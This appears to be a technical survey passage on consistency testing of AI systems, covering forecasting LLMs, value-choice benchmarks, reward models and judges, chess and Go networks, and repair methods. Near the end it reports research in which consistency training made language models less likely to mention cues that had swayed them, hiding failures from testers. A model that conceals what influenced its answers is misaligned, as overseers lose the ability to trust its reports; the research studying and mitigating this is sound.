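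Seeing its earlier answers can make a model's forecasts much more consistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 sets of related forecasts. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, the share of inconsistent sets fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

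A model that has just given an event a 70% probability can calculate that the opposite should get 30% without reassessing the event. Asking both questions in one chat therefore mainly tests whether the model can apply the rules of probability. Asking them in separate chats, as people do when they ask related questions on different days, tests whether it returns to the same estimate.

Filbry and colleagues also tested Bayes' rule in a game of Twenty Questions. They compared a model's beliefs about the hidden animal with those implied by its own estimates of how well each animal would fit each answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models in this experiment drifted away from Bayes' rule after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This is much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

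Forecasters that can search the web can still give inconsistent probabilities. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search on 1,587 questions from the summer of 2026, along with related questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. The average squared error on negations was 0.047, and its square root is a gap of about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the average squared error was 0.224, or about 47 points away from a total of 100%. A few very large gaps can raise these averages considerably.

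When one event implies another, as winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, the average violation was only about 0.02. Forecasts for an event and its negation break the negation rule if their sum differs at all from 100%, but forecasts for nested events fail only if the errors are large enough to reverse their order. The small average therefore doesn't show that the forecaster understood nested questions better.

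The forecaster searched for news separately for each question, so it could have found different evidence about an event and its opposite. Each forecast might then be reasonable given the articles it found. The inconsistency is still a fault of the whole system, which had access to the same news both times, but the language model may not have caused it.

### Choosing between values

When a model has to choose between two values, there may be no correct answer. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models in March and April 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. Some prompts asked the model to choose between values such as security and achievement, and others between types of evidence or sources of information. Each prompt also specified a professional field, how serious the situation was and how soon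 the decision was due.

Lee ran every combination in five variants and used four of the seven fields to measure how often all five value choices matched. They matched in 57.4% to 69.2% of groups, depending on the model. Coin tosses would match in 6.25% of groups, so the models had preferences. Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices matched in every group, which is necessarily true of any five choices between two options.

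Repeating identical prompts three to four weeks later produced the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. That rate compares two answers, while the full-agreement rate of 57.4% to 69.2% requires five to match, which is harder. When five answers don't all agree, 40% to 60% of the possible pairs still match. The share of matching pairs across the variants must therefore lie between 74% and 88%, which is closer to the repeat rate than the full-agreement rate is, but still lower.

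The five variants also differed in more than wording, because Lee asked the model to write its own dilemma each time. They shared a field, a deadline and a pair of values but told different stories. A sensible person might put security first in a story about a flood and personal freedom first in one about a curfew, so disagreement between variants does not prove an error. A sounder test would keep one story fixed and change only names, wording or the order of the options.

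Near-ties probably explain part of the disagreement too. Agreement was lowest for pairs of closely related values, such as security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), which all eight models ranked among their top three. If a model rates two options almost equally, a small detail can reasonably change its choice.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four versions, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The correct answer can change between versions, so this is not a pure invariance test, but the researchers know the correct answer to every version.

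Each model answered each question six times, and the results were used to estimate the share of questions it would get right every time. The table shows the top five models and the best Anthropic model, which came ninth.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times on one version | Right four times on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
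| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The top five models average about 97% on a single try and 86% when all 16 answers in a family must be right. Most of the drop comes from adding reworded versions, because repeating the same question four times lowers the average only to 95.5%. At that success rate, a model would get four unrelated questions all right about 83% of the time, not far below 86%. The lower score is therefore largely the result of small error rates accumulating over several questions, and does not show that rewording itself confuses the models. Still, a correct answer to one version is weak evidence that the model will get the others right.

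In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the altered detail and solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model that ignored every changed fact would do very well on tests that require its answer to stay the same, so testers also need pairs in which the correct answer changes.

These error rates do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered incorrectly. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after question collection ended, but the researchers used answers from tested models to check the questions for mistakes and to choose which version to drop from each family. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. People answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, but nobody measured how often the same person would get all four versions right repeatedly.

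### Reward models and model judges

Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers. A model judge is a learned value function for text because it estimates how good an answer is. A reward model does the same with a numerical score, which developers use to train other language models to produce high-scoring answers. Kelly and colleagues gave their judge a reference answer or a list of criteria. An essay or a piece of advice may have neither, in which case a tester has to compare related scores.

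Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers that people have ranked. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer z for a question x is

1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, z)])

where r is the reward model's score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction. A reward model could therefore give the same answer a score of 2 under one wording of the question and 7 under another without making an error. A sound rewording test has to compare two answers under each wording and check whether the difference between their scores stays the same.

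When a judge compares two answers directly, their order should not affect its verdict. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first, but 40% when it comes second. At least one of these estimates is off by 15 percentage points or more. Checking only that the judge picks the first answer half the time overall is a weaker test. A judge that always favoured the first answer on science questions and the second on history questions could pass it, even though swapping the answers would reverse its verdict on every pair.

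Model judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores, but the effect of length is hard to test fairly because an extra sentence may add something useful. Repeating a paragraph already in the answer adds no information, so a tester can require that the repetition not raise the score.

To test monotonicity, the tester can correct a mistake in an answer and check that the score does not fall. The correction has to be complete, because if the tester fixes a wrong number in a calculation only on the line where it first appears, the later lines no longer follow from the corrected one, and the edited answer may be worse than the original.

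A reward model can fail this test even if it has learned its task perfectly. It is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one. In those cases, an accurate model would give the corrected answer a lower score. The error would come from the ratings, much as a value function can accurately predict the results of a policy that plays badly.

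Two judges can also agree more closely on totals than on individual cases. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon identify the main cause of 1,492 failures. The judges attributed 73% and 72% of wrong answers to visual perception, but they chose the same cause in only 84% of individual cases. If each failure has one main cause, at least one judge was wrong in each of the remaining cases. Claude Fable 5.2 also reviewed the grading and found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be acceptable. This review covered only rejected answers, so it could not detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

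## What violations suggest about how a system reaches its decisions

A violation of a sound relation proves that at least one output is wrong, but people often draw a larger conclusion. If an engine's value for a chess position changes when someone rotates the board, they infer that the engine does not really work the position out. The argument has four steps:

1. A system that worked out its decisions from the rules of the task would treat equivalent cases alike.
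2. This system treats two equivalent cases differently.
3. So it does not work out its decisions from the rules.
4. So it relies on surface patterns, such as a king standing on its usual side of the board, and will fail wherever those patterns mislead.

Song and colleagues propose a hypothesis of this kind to explain language models' failures on rotated chessboards. The same violation can have several other causes, each with consequences that a tester can check.

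| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | Repeat the identical query | Repeats disagree about as much as the related pair |
| Unsound relation | Solve both cases exactly | The correct answers differ |
| Limited search | Allow more search | The gap shrinks |
| Unfamiliar input | Try equally unusual inputs that nobody has transformed | Errors are just as common |
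| Calculation mixed with shortcuts | Examine the network's intermediate results | A correct answer appears and then disappears |

### Random answers and misread questions

Step 2 requires that the system really treats the two cases differently. When Fluri and colleagues repeated forecasting questions word for word, GPT-3.5-turbo produced strong violations in only 6% of cases, far fewer than when they reworded the questions. Randomness does not plausibly explain Leela's violations, because Fluri and colleagues used settings that made its output almost perfectly repeatable. Song and colleagues asked each question only once, so they cannot tell how much of their models' inconsistency was random.

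A system can also give inconsistent answers without changing its estimate. Fluri and colleagues read the responses behind GPT-3.5-turbo's largest negation errors. In some, the model had missed the word "not". In others, it had interpreted the question correctly but reported the probability of the original event instead of its opposite. If a model makes the second error while its estimate for the event stays at 90%, it reports 90% for both the event and its opposite, and the two answers add up to 180% instead of 100%.

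Misreading also explains many of the failures on rotated chessboards. Song and colleagues asked six models about 500 rotated positions each and received 1,367 replies without a score. In 1,324 of these, the model called the position illegal, and in 818 it claimed that one side had more than one king, though every position had exactly one king per side. These failures began before the model evaluated the position, so they are weak evidence of how it judges positions it reads correctly. A tester could separate misreading from poor evaluation by first asking the model to list the pieces and their squares.

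As Martin and colleagues warn, an unsound relation can also mislead, because the system may then be right to treat the two cases differently.

### Calculation that stops early

Step 1 holds for a system that finishes its calculation, but no chess engine can do that in a complicated position. Stockfish violated all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks when it used its handwritten evaluation formula, which contains no learned patterns. Such formulas normally give a position and its colour-swapped version the same score, so the colour-swap violations probably came from the search. For example, a program may examine equally promising moves in the order of their squares. Flipping the board changes that order, so the program may examine different lines before it runs out of time.

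If more search removes a violation, the engine as a whole can find a consistent answer. The network may still rely on a misleading pattern, because search can correct an error whatever its cause.

Solved endgames show how large the network's errors are and how many of them search corrects. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with perfect play in three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, and used only positions where such a mistake was possible. The table combines their results for about 20.6 million positions from six kinds of four-piece endgame.

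| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong, fully trained | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With 400 simulations, the strong network made a mistake in about one position in 29,000. In the three-piece endgames it made none.

The remaining mistakes had different causes with and without search. In queen-against-rook endgames, the raw network erred most often at distances from checkmate with few possible positions. This suggests that it was trained on too few examples, although Haque and colleagues counted possible positions, not those that occurred in training. Search with 400 simulations corrected all the mistakes in positions close to checkmate, even rare ones, and left mistakes only in positions that required looking much further ahead.

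A little more search can also lead to a worse move. In one position, the raw network correctly preferred a winning pawn move, but the search switched to a king move that only draws, because the network slightly overestimated the value of the resulting position. The search still preferred the king move after 1,600 simulations, but played the pawn move from 2,700 simulations on. In another position, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find the right move. A violation that persists after a fourfold increase in search may therefore still be due to limited search.

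For language models, the closest equivalent of more search is more reasoning before the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of Song and colleagues' six models that reasoned first, did not do well. In 578 of its 2,376 numerical answers on the colour-swap, mirror and rotation tests, it claimed a forced checkmate where Stockfish had found none. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that reasoning fails to help. A fair test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.

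### Unfamiliar inputs

Pawnless and rotated boards are rare in the games from which chess systems learn, so a model may handle them badly whether or not they are compared with another board. Song and colleagues partly control for this. Their 500 positions already lacked pawns before rotation, but the six models left only 355 scores missing in total, compared with 1,367 after rotation, so the missing pawns are not the main problem.

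However, rotation also puts White's king in an unusual place. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, it stands on one of the two rows where Black's pieces start. A stricter control would use untransformed positions in which White's king had moved there during a game. If models failed equally often on these, the unusual placement would explain the failures.

A network can play much worse in unfamiliar positions even when no transformation is applied. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that plays without search and is rated 2750 in standard chess, comparable to a top grandmaster. It plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size. It consistently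 chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960 it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search.

Unfamiliarity and reliance on patterns are partly the same explanation, since playing badly on unfamiliar boards is part of what relying on patterns means. But one network can work from the rules in some parts of the task and rely on patterns in others. The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues still applied the rules of movement outside its training data, while its strategic judgement carried over less well.

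### Does Leela's network look ahead?

Researchers can also look for calculation inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network without its search. The network processes a position in 15 layers, and each layer holds a list of numbers for every square.

In one example, researchers gave a chess network a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information stored at h4 should influence its decision to play the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that spoils the solution. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the changed board.

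Replacing the numbers at the destination of the player's next move (h4 in the example) had a large effect, equivalent on average in the tenth layer to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that often carries information from the later move's destination back to the first move's. They then trained a simple program to read the later move's destination from the network's numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

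Critics reply that the network may have memorized patterns that span several moves. A memorized pattern with a knight on g6, a rook able to reach h4 and a king without an escape square would also make h4 important, and a program could read the rook's destination from it. Unfamiliar positions should distinguish the two explanations, because a general procedure would still work there but a memorized pattern might not. The critics also argue that if the network had found a forced checkmate, it should estimate the chance of winning at close to 100%. On composed chess problems, Leela's network often chose the right first move but gave only a moderate chance of winning. Some of these problems may be so hard that the network found the first move partly by luck, in which case they reveal little about positions it can handle.

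The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jenner and colleagues kept the roughly 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a much weaker network did not. They claim that look-ahead matters in positions like these and leave open how much it contributes to ordinary play. Their results would still hold if Leela's network relied mostly on patterns in ordinary play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence for both views. The network held some information about moves as far ahead as the seventh half-move. When a position offered two good lines, disrupting the squares used by one often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it compared alternatives. But the parts of the network involved varied with the type of position more than they should under a single general procedure. For example, they depended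 on whether the opponent captured the piece that had just moved.

### A correct answer that does not reach the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) found that the same network sometimes reaches the right move and then discards it. They calculated which move the network would choose if the layers after a given point added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found were also present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker.

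The discarded moves were mostly sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

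This supports their explanation but does not prove it. With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices are the right move more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so weakening the network's preference for safety may have helped partly by improving its guesses. Sandmann and colleagues ran these experiments on one network and do not explain exactly how that preference works.

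Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these puzzles would have pushed the network towards the solution, so the network had not simply learned a different goal.

A consistency test can detect this failure even if the tester doesn't know the solution. A network's preferred move should lead to the position that it values most highly for the player. In 97.0% of the discarded-solution puzzles, the network estimated a better chance of winning for the player after the correct move than after the one it chose. The solution was present in the network's earlier layers, so step 3 of the four-step argument fails, and the argument wrongly concludes that the network had not worked out the position. The violation shows that two outputs conflict, but finding the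 cause required looking inside the network.

Language models' written reasoning also provides evidence of this mixture, but less directly than Sandmann and colleagues' work, because it may leave out part of the computation and some companies release only summaries of it. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on Go problems with known answers, in which the player must save or capture a group of stones. On easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 found the right first move 52.0% of the time when choosing from four options, but 27.8% when it had to find the move itself. Random guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time, so the model had some ability to recognize good moves but often failed to come up with them. Bai and colleagues also used each model's written reasoning to reconstruct the lines of play it considered. Stronger models tried the correct move earlier and spent more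 of their effort on it.

### Brittle reasoning or an ordinary error rate?

A superhuman player that violates a symmetry once in thousands of positions could have a serious weakness, or it could simply make occasional mistakes like any other player. A short calculation favours the simpler explanation. Suppose an engine misjudges a fraction q of endgame positions, each of which is either a win or a draw. Let r be the chance that, when it misjudges a position, it also misjudges the mirror image. A pair violates the symmetry when exactly one of the two judgements is wrong, so in a sample that includes every position's mirror image,

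violation rate = 2q(1 − r)

If the engine misjudges one position in 29,000 and never misjudges both positions in a pair, two pairs in 29,000 will be violations. Ordinary mistakes are enough to produce these violations, so they don't by themselves show that the engine can't reason about chess, just as occasional blunders don't show that a grandmaster can't.

The calculation also suggests a way to test why the engine errs. If positions are difficult because they require deep search, their mirror images are equally difficult, so the engine should often fail on both and r should be high, whereas errors caused by the layout of the board should produce a low r. Near-ties can also lower r, since a tiny difference in evaluation may change the engine's choice, so the tester should look mainly at errors made by a wide margin. Solved endgames would be ideal for this test, but Haque and colleagues counted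 mirrored positions only once and left the consistency check for future work.

The argument that these systems are brittle is that a low average error rate offers little protection against an opponent who can choose the position. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its only loss followed a move by Lee that it had not predicted. The opponents that later beat KataGo repeatedly steered it into the same kind of mistake. Both programs were far stronger than these losses suggest.

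Clustered errors are easier to exploit than random ones. In Sandmann and colleagues' general set, 57% of the puzzles with a discarded solution involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. An opponent who knew this could look for sacrifices. But the full engine recovers these solutions with enough search, so the weakness matters most when the engine has little time.

A single violation is not enough to choose between the two views. A tester can collect many violations, look for a feature they share, and check whether the system fails more often on new positions with that feature than on similar positions without it. If so, the system has a weakness that someone could exploit. If no feature predicts the failures, an ordinary error rate is the better explanation, at least until someone finds such a feature. The explanation that Leela's raw network prefers safe moves has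 already passed part of this test, because reducing that preference recovered solutions in puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues had not used to choose the adjustment.

Violations can be useful warnings even when their cause is unknown. The mirror test on the indoor rover caught every faulty network but did not show whether the network had misread the image or chosen the wrong response to it.

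## Correcting a model with the violations found

Developers can often remove violations without knowing what caused them. Some repairs make a relation hold in every state, and others only make violations rarer, but none guarantees that the values are correct.

### Averaging over symmetric versions

A Go program can evaluate all eight rotations and reflections of a position and return the average. For n symmetries, the averaged value is

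v̄(s) = (1/n) Σ v(gs)

where the sum runs over all the symmetries g. This average is exactly invariant, and its error is at most the average of the separate errors:

v̄(hs) = (1/n) Σ v(ghs) = v̄(s)

|v̄(s) − V*(s)| = |(1/n) Σ [v(gs) − V*(gs)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ |v(gs) − V*(gs)|

The first line holds because, for any symmetry g, applying g after every symmetry h produces each symmetry exactly once. The second holds because V*(gs) = V*(s) and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

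The average can still be badly wrong. The Go network described earlier returned 0.6 for seven versions of a position and 0.1 for the eighth, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. The average is about 0.54. If the position is lost, all eight estimates are too high, so their errors don't cancel. The average is then off by 0.54, while the best single estimate was off by 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues calculate how well averaging works against random errors. If K errors have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by

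[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Averaging reduces the variance to an eighth if the eight errors are independent, but only to 56% if the correlation between them is 0.5. It also takes eight evaluations per position, which the program could otherwise use to search further.

Averaging can introduce errors if the relation is unsound. For example, if White can draw only by castling, a perfect network would return 0 for the position and −1 for its mirror image, where White cannot castle. Averaging would change both values to −0.5.

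An ordering violation can be corrected by replacing the estimates for a list of states with the nearest values in the required order. If the values of three states should never decrease from one to the next and the network returns 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the corrected values are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. If the true values follow the required order, this cannot increase the total squared error, but it corrects only the states on the list.

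### Building the relation into the network

A network can also satisfy a relation by design. In the column with a reward at both ends, let x1 and x2 be the distances to the two ends. A network that computes

h(f(x1) + f(x2))

gives the same value when the distances are exchanged, whatever functions f and h it learns. Networks for images and game boards use the same idea, applying each learned pattern detector in every orientation.

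A designer can enforce monotonicity by forbidding negative weights. If every unit is a ReLU, raising an input then never lowers the output, but the network can only represent curves that keep the same slope or become steeper. It could not learn that extra fuel helps a spacecraft at first and then makes no difference, so designers also need other kinds of units.

These guarantees cover the network but not necessarily the whole program. The search can make the final values asymmetric again, as probably happened with Stockfish's handwritten formula.

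### Transformed examples and penalties

Training on transformed examples requires no change to the network. The developer adds rotated copies of each position to the training data, with the moves rotated to match. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if K symmetric versions are available for a share p of the data, the effective amount of data grows by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)p, so eight versions of half the data give a factor of 4.5. The gain is smaller if the versions share errors. For example, when a blunder decides a game, every rotated copy has the same misleading result. The network may still violate the symmetry on new positions.

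To reduce violations of a symmetry or an ordering, the developer can add a penalty to the usual training error, equal to a multiple of the squared violation gap. A larger multiple removes more violations but leaves the model less freedom to fit the rewards, and a constant function would reduce the penalty to zero.

Most such methods require the developer to supply the relation. Geometric coherence regularization, which Zhang and colleagues described in February 2026, instead learns the relations during training. It finds symmetries by training pairs of transformations, one for the network's internal description of a state and one for the action labels. It penalizes differences between the action values before and after each transformation. Other penalties keep the transformations similar to true symmetries, for example by requiring each to be reversible.

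The method finds orderings by comparing current values with the targets that ordinary training produces, and uses the differences to suggest which of two similar states should rank higher. It adds the most reliable suggestions first and skips any that would create a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. It then penalizes values that break the resulting order. A stricter version builds the constraints into each training step instead.

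These relations may be false because they come from the network's own estimates. The method therefore gives a symmetry less weight wherever it produces a large disagreement. That is sensible if the symmetry fails there, but a serious violation of a true symmetry also produces a large disagreement, so the method would correct it less than a mild one.

In a grid world with rotations and reflections, the method earned an average final reward of −136.7, against −164.6 for the better of two standard methods. Without relabelling the actions, it earned −139.8, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. Relabelling helped more in a task that shuffled the action labels in every episode, raising the reward from 2.0 to 3.7.

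Some of the comparisons are weak. In pole balancing, both standard methods earned less than 10, while pushing at random usually earns about 20. The experiments also measured reward and learning speed but not violation rates, so they don't show that the trained value functions were more consistent.

### Extending the rules a policy already follows

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* describes LEGIBLE, a method that uses metamorphic relations to correct a policy without retraining it. LEGIBLE first runs the policy for 600 episodes and extracts simple rules that match the policy's behaviour at least 90% of the time. In Pac-Man, one such rule is not to go north when there is a wall to the north.

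LEGIBLE then extends each rule to related situations. Rotating the Pac-Man rule produces corresponding rules for walls to the east, south and west. On a highway, a rule about one nearby car becomes a rule about the others, and a rule for changing to the left lane becomes one for changing to the right.

Finally, LEGIBLE runs the policy again and overrides its actions whenever an extended rule applies. If this raises the average reward by a statistically significant amount, the policy has a weakness that the rules can correct. LEGIBLE then combines the useful sets of rules, keeping each one only if it raises the reward further. The table shows average rewards for five of the 11 environments.

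| Environment | Original policy | With extended rules | After twice the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, full-sized level | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Pac-Man, small level without capsules | 450.6 | 635.7 | 447.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

The rules raised the average reward in all 11 environments, and they raised it more than doubling the amount of training did. It is less clear that the metamorphic relations caused the improvement. In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated ones. But in three of the five driving environments, random rules revealed more weaknesses than the extended rules. The study did not combine the best random rules in the same way, and doing so might have produced similar gains there.

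LEGIBLE selects rules by whether they raise the reward, not by whether they are sound. This can filter out bad relations, but the corrected policy may still violate good ones wherever no rule applies.

### Training from the states where a policy fails

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses relaxation tests during training. Before training, a fuzzer collects 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in which one is an easier version of the other. At regular intervals during training, the program runs the current policy several times from both states in each pair. If the policy earns a lower reward from the easier state in every comparison, the program adds that state to a list of bug states.

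Some training episodes then start from a state on this list. The probability of this is

α(1 − Δ)

where Δ measures how much the reward has been changing from one episode to the next and α is usually 0.5. When rewards are stable, up to half the episodes start from bug states. When they fluctuate, more episodes begin from ordinary starting states, so that the policy doesn't forget the main task. States that fail repeated tests appear on the list several times and are therefore chosen more often.

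Eniser and colleagues trained five policies with this method and five without it in each of six environments, then compared policies with similar rewards. Policies trained with the method had clearly fewer bugs in Lunar Lander and Highway and slightly fewer in two simple grid games. Results were mixed in Bipedal Walker and in an intersection environment, where policies in one reward range had more bugs than those from standard training. High-reward policies were also slightly rarer with the method. In one of the grid games, the tests found so few bugs that training risked overfitting to them, so the researchers lowered α to 0.35.

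The bug count can fall without the policy improving, because it compares two results of the same policy. A violation disappears if the policy does better in the easier state or worse in the harder one. Comparing policies with similar rewards reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because the rewards come from ordinary starting states.

### Does fixing one relation fix others?

Fluri and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt, as a simple substitute for training. They told the forecasting models to write down the opposite of each question, consider both, and give probabilities that add up to 100%. The table shows strong violations before and after this change. The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are.

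| Model | Temperature | Negation | Rewording | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 10.9% → 2.9% | 12.5% → 17.3% | 58.8% → 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 8.6% → 4.6% | 14.4% → 9.6% | 74.5% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 52.6% → 37.1% | 30.8% → 41.3% | 68.6% → 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 58.9% → 36.0% | 22.1% → 26.0% | 64.7% → 45.1% |

At temperature 0, GPT-4 improved on negation, but its rewording violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104 questions. At temperature 0.5, they fell by five. These results are too noisy to show that fixing negation increases rewording violations, but they give no reason to expect that it reduces them.

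Correcting forecasts one at a time may not fix the inconsistency it targets. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts each answer to agree with its answers to related questions. Suppose its unadjusted answers are 50% for an event, 60% for the opposite, and 70% for the opposite of the opposite, which is the original event reworded. When asked about the event, the forecaster adjusts the first answer against the second and gives 45%. When asked about the opposite, it adjusts the second answer against the third and gives about 44%. The two corrected forecasts add up to 89%, about as far from 100% as the original 110%.

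Later training experiments provide better evidence that improvements can carry over to changes not used in training. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with a penalty for giving paraphrases different scores, then tested it on 28 changes to prompts and answers, including typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The table shows how often the standard and penalized models ranked the better answer first.

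| Questions | Unchanged text | Changed text | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The penalty helped with changes that were not part of training. On hard chat questions, the drop in accuracy from changes other than paraphrasing shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing stayed almost the same. But the penalized model was less accurate on unchanged text in every category, which makes its drops look smaller. On safety questions, it was also less accurate on changed text, and it was more consistent only because its accuracy on unchanged text fell further. Wu and colleagues also found that language models trained with penalized reward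 models won up to 59% of comparisons against those trained with a standard one.

Results for language models that answer questions directly are mixed. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models to ignore an added argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on five other misleading cues. Standard consistency training, which teaches a model to repeat the response it gave without the cue, reduced the influence of the other cues on Llama 3.1 8B. It did not reduce their average influence on GPT OSS 20B, and it made that model more susceptible to one cue.

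This training also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had swayed them, so the remaining failures became harder to spot. Imran and colleagues therefore developed a method that trains only how often the model follows the cue. If the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, training pushes the 40% towards 5% and doesn't constrain the rest of the response. This reduced the average influence of cues not used in training on both models, and the models mostly continued to mention those cues.

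*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as rewarding agreement without labelled correct answers. Without those labels, the training can make a model worse. For example, if a network gives 0.62 and 0.20 to two equivalent drawn positions, training can remove the gap by raising the second value to 0.62, which triples the error for that position.

### Keeping some relations for testing

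Once a developer enforces a relation, passing the test for it is weaker evidence that the model is good. A program that averages its network's values over all eight symmetries passes every rotation test, however bad the network is. The developer can still test the network before averaging and treat a large spread among the eight values as a warning that the position needs more search.

Eniser and colleagues trained policies on violations and counted bugs on the same pool of state pairs that supplied the starting states for training, so the policies may have improved mainly on those states. Testing them on a second pool, never used in training, would show whether they also improved on other states.

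If a model was trained to satisfy the relation being tested, testing it on new states is not enough, and testers should also keep some kinds of change out of training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained language models on some ways of formatting a question and tested them on five others. Using more training formats generally improved agreement on the unseen ones. In one of four datasets, the results dipped slightly with ten training formats and improved only with 15, but that dataset has only 15 formats, so the result with 15 does not measure agreement on unseen formats.

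Held-back relations also must not follow from the enforced ones. If a network gives every position the same value after a 90° rotation, it must also do so after a 180° rotation, which is just two 90° rotations. For a chess network with built-in rotations and reflections, the colour swap and the forced-move check would be more informative.

This becomes harder as developers train on more relations. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models directly to answer consistently when someone rewords a question or changes irrelevant details about the user. These are among the relations testers use most. Fluri and colleagues point out that developers can train and test against only a finite number of relations. Held-back relations also stop being an independent test if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions of a model, because this favours versions that happen to pass.
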